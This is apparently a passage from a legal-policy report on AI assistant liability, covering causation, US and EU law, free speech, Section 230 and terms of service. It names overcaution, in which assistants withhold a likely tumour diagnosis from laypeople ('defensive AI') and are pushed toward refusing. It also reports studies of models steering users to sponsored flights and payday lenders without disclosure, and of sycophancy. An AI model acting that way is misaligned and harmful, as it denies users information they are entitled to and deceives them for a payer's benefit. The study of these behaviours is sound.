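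The assistant can also undermine its own warnings by answering confidently. In *Defensive AI*, David Gringras, a public health researcher at Harvard, makes this point about medical disclaimers using *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978). New York City had posted guards at school crossings for so long that parents relied on them. When a guard was absent one day and a car struck a child, the court held the city liable. Gringras compares a disclaimer beneath confident, personal medical advice to a sign denying responsibility for pedestrians while a guard in full uniform stands beside it. The comparison seems fair for a health feature that a company advertises as reliable, but it is weaker for a general assistant that repeats its doubts within the answer.

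### When the injury is the user's own act

A claimant must also prove that the defect caused her injury. In the invented example, long conversations contributed to 50 injuries, and a break for every user would have prevented 20 of them. The chance that the break would have prevented any one person's injury is therefore 40 per cent. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, so all 50 people would lose on the statistics alone, even though the design failed the risk-utility test. A claimant would need evidence about her own case, such as a transcript showing that she had been calm for the first two hours.

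A few doctrines reduce this burden. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (Washington, 1983), which Gringras discusses, a missed diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent, and the court allowed recovery for the lost fourteen points. Courts have mostly confined this "lost chance" rule to medical malpractice, so a user would have to persuade a judge to extend it. Gringras also points out that conversations with AI leave exact, timestamped records of what the user read, while a dispute over what a doctor said often depends on memory. The records can't show what the user would have done without reading the AI's answers.

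The company will add that she chose to harm herself. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused a mental illness that took away the person's self-control, or had taken charge of someone it knew to be at risk, as a psychiatric hospital does. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), a surgeon killed himself months after a car crash that left him with seizures, and New York's highest court held that his suicide did not automatically relieve the other driver of liability.

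Users who allege that an assistant drove them into psychosis fit the mental illness exception best. A user who was already depressed, and whom the assistant failed to help, fits it much less well. She could argue instead that the company should have foreseen her injury. A company that has written a protocol for suicidal users plainly expects to have some, so it would be awkward for it to call her injury unforeseeable. A jury might still reduce her damages for her own part in the injury.

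The same issue is harder when a user commits a crime against someone else. A killer's decision is usually further removed from anything the company did, and courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate violence unless it was foreseeable. The case is stronger if the assistant helped plan the attack than if it only failed to discourage the user.

### Would liability teach assistants to refuse?

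A company that fears these claims could train its assistant to say as little as possible about debt, illness or despair. Such caution would also injure people. Gringras describes a patient with persistent headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss, which suggest a pituitary tumour. The assistant tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes. When a physician asks about the same symptoms, it names the possible tumour and recommends an urgent scan. Gringras reports this pattern in IatroBench, his study of six leading models, and calls it "defensive AI", after the defensive medicine doctors practise to avoid lawsuits.

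The incentive is lopsided because an alarming answer leaves an obvious plaintiff, while a person who got a vague answer may never connect it with the illness that followed. Gringras thinks the law can correct this. He argues that withholding the information is itself a design defect, which is unusually easy to prove because physicians are already using the safer alternative. He also relies on a rule in the second Restatement of Torts that someone who begins to help another person, without any duty to do so, can be liable for helping carelessly if this increases the danger. False reassurance increases the danger by making the patient less likely to see a doctor.

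The design argument has merit, but the physician's version isn't necessarily safer for everyone. A physician can examine the patient and rule out other conditions, which a frightened layperson may not be able to do. Gringras answers that the company could add context and say how uncertain the diagnosis is, which seems right for the headache case.

The rule about careless help makes a company liable when its help leaves someone worse off than no help would have. An assistant that refused to discuss symptoms would leave the patient as worried as before and just as likely to call a doctor. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to avoid half-answers, but they could do so by refusing to answer at all, a problem he doesn't resolve. OpenAI says that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Gringras, and some of them have no doctor to call.

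The risk-utility test can account for this because it weighs the benefits of a safer design against the harm done by refusals, like the four injuries from the universal break in the example. The test works only if someone presents evidence of that harm in court. The company has every reason to do so when a plaintiff demands more caution, so jury decisions are less of a danger than what companies do beforehand to avoid being sued.

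### The AI LEAD Act

A statute could change much of what the claimant has to prove. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025 as S. 2937, would make every AI system a product. It would also create a federal right to sue the developer on any of four grounds:

- carelessness in the design
- carelessness in giving instructions or warnings
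- failure to live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific claim or promise about the product
- a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, for which the developer is liable however careful it was

The bill counts the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning as part of the design. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had meant the assistant to flatter people. The warranty ground could also cover promises. If the assistant told the woman that it would find her the best loan, and a court treated this as the developer's own statement, she would need to prove only that the loan was not the best and that this harmed her.

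The definition of harm is much broader than in ordinary product law. It covers physical injury and damage to other property, as well as financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, and distortion of a person's behaviour that would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". That last phrase might apply only to distorted behaviour or to everything in the same clause, including anguish and distress. If it applies to everything, a user whose assistant made her miserable in some undramatic way would have no claim. Because the definition includes financial injury, the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle to her claim over the expensive loan. But she would have no claim over a hotel booking that earned the company a secret commission and cost her nothing.

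A plaintiff would still usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed to prove a defective design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill sets this requirement for claims of careless design but leaves unclear whether it also applies to strict liability claims. The bill lets a court infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from defects and wasn't caused solely by something else. A court might do so if an assistant explained suicide methods to a child, but probably not if a user declined slowly over several months, since people decline for many other reasons. A system that violates an applicable product safety law counts as defective for the risk that law addresses, so the lack of a required crisis protocol could be enough to prove that a companion chatbot was defective in that respect.

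An adequate warning would have to tell an ordinary user enough about the foreseeable risks and how to use the assistant safely. Developers need not warn about risks that are open and obvious, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a minor. The warning "AI can make mistakes" would be a poor defence against a child's claim that the assistant had encouraged emotional dependence.

The deployer has a secondary role. It is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is also being sued and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and try to recover the money afterwards. This protects the claimant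 when a small American app runs on a foreign company's model. However, the definition of a deployer is too wide, because it includes anyone who operates an AI system for personal use, even the claimant herself.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. The question may not arise soon, because the bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to *AI LEAD Act*, an entry on the bill-tracking site Policy Soup. Like Warner's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

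A similar Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), deals more directly with over-refusal. It would require the claimant's alternative design to reduce the risk "without significantly impairing the usefulness of the product" to its intended users, so an assistant that refused every medical question would not qualify. The bill would also presume that a product has no defect if the deployer has documented its testing, reduced foreseeable risks and disclosed them. The version introduced in February 2026 joins its three grounds of liability with "and", presumably by mistake, so a claimant would apparently have to prove a careless design, a careless warning and a broken warranty.

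### The European directive

Software is a product under European Union Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law and which member states must put into effect by December 9, 2026. The directive covers software however the company supplies it, including over the internet, and specifically names AI systems. It also applies to free products if a business supplies them. The maker of an app and the maker of a defective model inside it can each be liable for all the damage, so an injured user doesn't have to work out which one was responsible.

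The directive does not treat information as a product, which brings back the American difficulty of separating design from content. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI company could argue that its assistant's advice is also information. But the directive's introduction says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A trained tendency to encourage despair looks more like such behaviour than like the newspaper's error, while a single wrong dose in an otherwise careful answer is closer to that error.

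A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court considers how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning, and what its intended users need. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company could not defend a dangerous companion app by listing everything that might go wrong.

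The directive covers death, personal injury (including "medically recognised" damage to psychological health), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The woman could claim if a doctor diagnosed depression, but not if the conversation merely left her feeling worse. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it excludes the expensive loan and the overpriced hotel, as American law does. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, a bank that leaves its customer to bear the losses an AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people, but not for lost money.

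The rules on evidence help a claimant who can't see inside the model. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, perhaps with the transcript and a diagnosis, the company must disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of long conversations. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

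These rules would add less in the United States, where plaintiffs can already demand a defendant's internal documents before trial and need to prove only that their case is more likely than not. The presumptions matter most in European countries where courts demand a high degree of probability and parties can obtain few documents from each other. An American claimant would gain more from the rule on warnings and from not having to propose a better design.

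The directive also handles updates better. A company stays responsible for defects that appear after release, as long as it controls the software, and a substantial modification counts as a new product from the day the company makes it. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Existing assistants stay under the old law, but *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (Jones Day, 2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. A new model that changed the assistant's risks in ways the company hadn't foreseen would probably count as substantial, but a correction to its tone probably wouldn't.

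The directive doesn't bind companies directly, so users depend on national laws, many of which are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on October 8, but that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4.

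The national laws will also differ. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It might use this defence for harms, such as delusions, that experts recognised only after many people had used the product. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Germany and several other countries are keeping the defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. They add that the Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which could help users whose distress has no diagnosis.

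Each country's general law governs claims outside the directive, including those over money. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove a company's fault. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), wants a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided over it in October.

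### "Products, not people"

Three American advocacy groups have proposed a much stricter rule. Their model legislation, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), starts from the premise that chatbots are "products, not people". Its liability section declares chatbots to be products and requires the company to ensure that using one does not cause injury. The company must pay for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took all reasonable care.

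The section never mentions a defect. Read literally, it would require the woman to prove only that the chatbot injured her, so the case would be almost entirely about causation. She could skip the alternative design, the replays and the argument about warnings. The wording partly follows section 402A of the second Restatement, but 402A requires a "defective condition". Under this rule, companies would also have more reason to make their chatbots refuse too often, because they could not defend a frank answer by showing that it helped far more people than it hurt. The rule protects only injured users, so a stranger whom a user attacked would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

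The model bill would also require companies to assess their chatbots for suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and to publish information about the results at least every three months. A claimant could use that information as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

The bill also affects the fiduciary model. It forbids a company to suggest, in its advertising or through the chatbot, that the output is equivalent to the work of a doctor, a lawyer or a "certified financial fiduciary". The company also may not tell users that their chats are confidential. Users could sue over such claims and recover $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A company that obeyed would give users fewer reasons to think it had undertaken to act for them, so it would be less likely to become a fiduciary under a test like Marks's. But the bill preserves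 claims under other law, and if a company made the prohibited claims, they would be good evidence that it was a fiduciary.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act, on July 9, 2026. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which helped write the model bill, lists monthly risk assessments, a ban on claims to give qualified medical, financial or legal advice, and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individuals among the federal bill's provisions. EPIC repeats the slogan about products but lists neither a declaration that chatbots are products nor liability without fault. If the federal bill omits both, a user suing over an injury would still have to prove a defect under state law.

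## Do free-speech rights, platform immunity or terms of service block either model?

A user may prove that an AI company was disloyal, or that its assistant was defective, and still lose. The company can argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the assistant's words, that a federal statute makes the company immune, or that the user gave up the claim when opening an account.

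### Speech between an adviser and a client

Free speech was already a problem for Balkin's proposal in 2016. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court had struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors, and technology companies could cite that decision against many privacy rules. Balkin answered that the law already restricts professionals' speech. A lawyer may not publish a client's secrets, and a doctor can't defeat a malpractice suit by calling her bad advice an opinion. He argued that the Constitution allows this because the professional is speaking within a relationship in which the client depends on her, not taking part in public debate. If an online company has a similar relationship with its users, a legislature could regulate it on the same basis.

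The Supreme Court later undermined part of this argument in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law that made certain pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded abortions. The Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection, but it kept two exceptions. A state may require speakers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and it may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally burdens speech.

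The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made Balkin's position even harder to defend. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban as it applied to her. The Court held, eight to one, that the ban discriminated by viewpoint, because she could help a client accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, which had applied too lenient a test.

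Balkin can therefore no longer rely on a general rule that advice within a relationship of trust gets less protection. But much of the duty of loyalty doesn't concern the content of advice. A ban on secret commissions restricts a payment and leaves the company free to recommend any lender it honestly prefers. A rule requiring the company to disclose the payment fits the first *NIFLA* exception almost exactly.

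A ban on telling lenders about a user's debts is easier to challenge, because of *Sorrell*, but a promise by the company would make the ban easier to defend. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a newspaper broke its promise to keep a source's name secret, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop the source from recovering damages. The newspaper had taken on the obligation itself, and an AI company that promised confidentiality, or promised to act for the user, would be in much the same position. Marks's test, which considers what the company and its assistant told the user, therefore has a constitutional advantage over a statute that imposes duties on companies that promised nothing.

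The late-night conversation is the difficult case. If a regulator fined a company because its assistant had agreed with the woman that her situation was hopeless, it would be punishing the company for particular words, and would need a view about which words were better. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter in *Chiles*, warned that the decision endangers state rules requiring counsellors to promote their clients' "best interests", since a state can't enforce such a rule without deciding what the counsellor should have said. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, was less alarmed, writing that viewpoint-neutral laws about the content of medical speech would raise a harder question, which the Court had left open. A ban on self-dealing is easier to defend as neutral than a duty to give good advice, because it depends on why the company gave the advice.

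The Supreme Court rejected Colorado's comparison of its ban to malpractice law, for reasons that matter to both models. A malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty injured him, and the Court thought that such "exacting proof requirements" may leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado could punish a counsellor without showing that anyone was hurt. This reasoning could be a problem for fiduciary claims that don't require a loss. Disgorgement of a commission should survive, since courts have ordered it for centuries and it takes money without restricting speech. A penalty for a disloyal conversation that injured nobody has no comparable history. The Court also refused to let states combine several old traditions into a broader new one, so a company could object to a duty for chatbots assembled from the separate duties of trustees, doctors and lawyers.

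### Is a harmful reply protected speech?

Product liability requires an injury, which is the feature the Court valued in malpractice law. Its weakness is that the injuries usually follow from words. In Garcia's case, Character Technologies compared its chatbots to non-player characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The comparison was well chosen, because the Supreme Court had held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games.

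Judge Conway replied that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. According to an article on the Free Speech Center's website, she was "not prepared" to treat them as speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. That right helps the company only if the chatbot's output is speech, and the case settled before she decided whether it is.

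In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) makes two arguments that Conway was wrong. One rests on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the post office could not make a man return a card before it delivered communist propaganda from China. Barthold concludes that readers may receive ideas from any source, including a machine. He adds that the government can't get around this right by making companies liable. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court reasoned that a bookseller who was strictly liable for obscene books would stock fewer books of every kind, which would limit what his customers could read.

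Barthold also argues that the company exercises editorial control by choosing the training data, the goals of training and the limits on what the model will discuss. He compares this to a social network's choices about which posts to show, which the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Conway had relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in that case, in which she questioned whether a decision left to an AI system still reflects a human's expressive choice. Barthold responds that the organisers of a Boston parade had First Amendment protection even though they let in almost everyone and did not edit the marchers' messages. FIRE, a free-speech group, likewise argued in a brief that Conway had departed from a tradition of protecting new media.

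Barthold is probably right that an assistant's output is speech. Otherwise, a government could forbid assistants to criticise it. But a company could still be liable for that output, since people have long been able to sue over some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation suit against Google. Starbuck says that Google's chatbot Bard, Gemini's predecessor, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge, Meghan Adams, said that the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

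Negligence and product claims over a conversation don't fit those old categories as neatly, but the private setting helps the user. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected people who picketed a soldier's funeral largely because their signs addressed public issues, and it noted that speech on purely private matters often gets less protection. One woman's fear of her debts is about as private as a subject can be. But the same assistant may also discuss elections, and if the company retrained it after losing her case, those answers might change too.

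Plaintiffs try to avoid the free-speech question by arguing that they object to a chatbot's design, which is conduct. Barthold replies that a chatbot's whole purpose is to produce speech, so a duty to design it carefully is a duty to censor it. He adds that books are products too, and that a book with an exploding binding is defective but one that merely causes distress is not.

Free speech is a good defense against a claim that the assistant should have disagreed with the user. It works less well against a claim about a missing age check, or a false message that a human was taking over, because the claimant doesn't object to any idea. A compulsory break after ninety minutes interrupts speech, but it interrupts every opinion equally, and courts apply a less demanding test to such rules. A claim about training on user approval falls somewhere in between, because the claimant's lawyers would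 attack a training method, but the safer method would be safer only because it changed what the assistant tells people.

Barthold would still let states prohibit false claims to hold a licence and deception that encourages people to rely on a chatbot instead of a professional. He also accepts that some plaintiffs might succeed if a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, but thinks they should have to meet a high standard of proof.

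The free-speech defence therefore threatens a typical product claim more than a claim for a secret commission. If a regulator could enforce a fiduciary duty to comfort people well without proof of injury, that duty would be more vulnerable to the defence than either claim.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, largely to protect online services from liability for what their users post. Courts cannot treat such a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the writer but generally not Facebook. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

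That definition is a problem for AI companies, because the assistant's reply did not exist until the company's model generated it. A newspaper columnist who learned from other people's writing and answers readers' letters is still the author of the column, which weakens any argument by the company that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user supplied the prompt. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 against Garcia. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work, and said that the statute "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed removing the doubt by excluding generative AI from the immunity.

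Courts have largely not yet decided how platform immunity applies to generative AI products, according to the law firm Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026). The closest rulings involve advertising on Facebook. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal court in California declined to apply the immunity at an early stage because Meta's tools might have contributed enough to the advertisements to make Meta partly responsible for them.

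*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares *Bouck* with *Suddeth*, another case about a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. The *Bouck* plaintiffs, who alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the advertisements, overcame Section 230, but the *Suddeth* plaintiffs, who complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, did not. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims.

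Other courts have set different limits on immunity. A California federal court held in 2024 that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. The same year, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. It reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. The more successfully an AI company argues that an assistant's output reflects its own editorial choices, the harder it becomes to claim Section 230 immunity on the ground that somebody else provided the information.

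Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises the view of two of the firm's lawyers that courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases under Section 230 before hearing evidence. Losing at that stage has also become more burdensome for defendants on the West Coast, where the federal appeals court in August 2026 dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against a judge's denial of immunity. Under Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a company in Meta's position ordinarily has to continue with the case, which may include handing over internal documents, before it can appeal.

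Section 230 should do little to block a product claim over the late-night conversation, because the company's own model wrote the harmful text. It could matter more to a fiduciary claim over the loan. An assistant that displays lenders' own offers, ordered by commission, acts much like Facebook's algorithms in *Suddeth*. The woman would reply that she is suing over a secret payment, not over the publication of the offers. Her reply would be much stronger if the assistant had written that one of the loans was the best for her. The hotel booking is an easier case for the fiduciary model. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the West Coast appeals court held that Section 230 did not stop a city from regulating the bookings a rental website processed, because a booking is a transaction. Section 230 is therefore more likely to block fiduciary claims than product claims, but mainly when the assistant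 works like a search engine.

### What did the user agree to?

Contract is the most ordinary defence, and may be the most useful to companies. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice" and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. American users also agreed to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and not to bring class actions, unless they opted out within thirty days of opening an account.

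A disclaimer in the terms of service is meant to prevent a duty from arising, a liability cap limits the damages for a breach, and an arbitration clause determines who hears the claim and whether users can bring it as a group.

Disclaimers and liability caps do little against a product claim for bodily injury. Under the third Restatement, the seller of a new product can't use them to bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person. The European directive also forbids companies to exclude their liability by contract. Some injured people, such as the widow of the man killed at Florida State University, never agreed to the terms. Minors can usually cancel their contracts.

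The fiduciary model is more vulnerable to terms of service, because its duty depends on the relationship between the company and the user. Once a company is a fiduciary, a general clause in its terms does not establish the specific, informed consent that agency law requires for a conflict of interest. But the company will argue that it never became a fiduciary, since it told the user at the start not to treat the assistant as a professional adviser. Marks thinks that boilerplate should not remove fiduciary duties. That seems right if the company advertised an adviser or the assistant told the woman it was on her side, because those statements were far more likely to influence her than terms she probably never read. Without such statements, the disclaimer is reasonable evidence that the company did not agree to act on her behalf.

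Marks's approach doesn't solve the arbitration problem. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses, and the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that states can't refuse to enforce one merely because it rules out class actions. A judge who ignored the disclaimer might still have to send the woman to an arbitrator. The damages for a suicide or serious injury may justify an individual arbitration, but the damages for a small hotel commission would not, so a ban on class actions could let the company keep nearly all it earned from such commissions.

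An arbitration clause may not protect every company involved. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over its cloud-computing arrangement with OpenAI, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim. The dispute was about competition, so it offers only weak guidance for a user who wants to sue the developer behind another company's app.

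Congress could override these clauses, and the two main bills would do so differently. The discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office says that no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive, limit or modify an agent's duties. This is stricter than Marks's position and agency law, because a user couldn't release the company even by knowingly accepting a particular conflict. The draft doesn't mention arbitration, but it relies on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement, and arbitration agreements between users and companies don't bind the commission. A user who brought her own fiduciary claim under state law would still face an arbitration clause.

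The AI LEAD Act would limit how far terms of service can restrict a user's own lawsuit. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a contract term would be unenforceable if it waives a right, rules out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability. The Act would also expressly allow class actions. The protection extends to state-law claims related to harm caused by an AI system, so it could cover a fiduciary claim over an expensive loan.

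The AI LEAD Act appears to cover both arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, because an arbitration clause rules out a forum, the courts, and a class-action waiver rules out a procedure. But the bill's summary doesn't use the word "arbitration", and the Supreme Court has required a clear instruction from Congress before reading a later statute as overriding the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The bill's sponsors would be wise to name arbitration explicitly, as Congress did in 2022 when it ended compulsory arbitration of sexual harassment claims.

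## How do AI assistants manipulate the people who use them?

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or hides relevant facts instead of giving them reasons. The woman who wanted a loan, some comfort and a hotel could face it with each request. The assistant could steer her to a lender or hotel that pays the company, without telling her about the payment. It could press her to keep talking when she wants to go to bed. It could also agree with her when doing so is inaccurate or bad for her, which researchers call sycophancy, and she might rate it more highly as a result.

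### Steering towards whoever pays

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain sponsoring airlines, but did not order them to. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, each model could choose between two, one of which was sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent).

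In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least sometimes. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured sponsors less than most, almost never disclosed it. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so an audit that checked only for false claims would have missed these omissions.

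Telling a model to be loyal did not always work either. When the system prompt told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in some tests over 90 per cent of the time. An instruction in the prompt may not be enough, so a company that promises loyalty would have to test its assistant.

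Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight in 47 per cent of trials. In another test, similar to the loan example, the system prompt told a general assistant to promote payday lenders, and a simulated user described being in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted one in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so some may have been warnings. They checked 30 replies and estimated the error rate at below 2 per cent, but 30 is too few to be confident of that.

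Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero in OpenAI's models. This helps someone who suspects a bias and has alternatives to compare. Maier and colleagues do not think price comparison would solve the payday loan problem.

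In their first attempt at the flight experiment, the model that graded the replies used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. As a result, the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7 per cent, when the original results implied about 65. A certifier who made the same mistake would have certified a disloyal agent as loyal.

The customers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people follow such recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and others a chat assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20 per cent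 of the time. Afterwards they asked participants which books the system had promoted. The last column of the table gives the share of those answers that were right, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
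| Assistant tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In one experiment, replacing a search engine with a chat assistant had little effect on people's choices until the researchers told the assistant to persuade them. Even then, the assistant seldom made things up. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics, but it suggests that a ban on false advertising would miss much of the steering.

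The labels may have helped a little. With the labels and a warning, 55.5 per cent of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent in the other group. The difference was small enough to be chance, and the two groups took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable.

It is less clear that the steering hurt participants. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the assistant had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of persuaded participants who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Most would struggle to prove that they had lost anything. But the books were cheap, and the researchers had picked at random which ones to promote. A lender may pay for referrals because its loans are expensive, and a bad loan can cost a borrower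 thousands of dollars.

### What happens in real products?

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered adults on the free tier and the low-cost Go subscription, while the more expensive tiers had no ads. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. Free users could opt out of ads in return for fewer messages a day. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reported in January that labelled ads would appear below the answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI also said it would not optimise for engagement.

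If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its ads resemble the neutral placement in the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose. But a company could move from placing ads to persuading people by changing a few lines of a system prompt. The money at stake is already considerable. Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

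Anthropic, by contrast, said in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that Claude would remain free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, because the company wants Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". This is close to the kind of public commitment that Marks would count towards fiduciary status. A user who later discovered a secret commission could quote the statement against the company.

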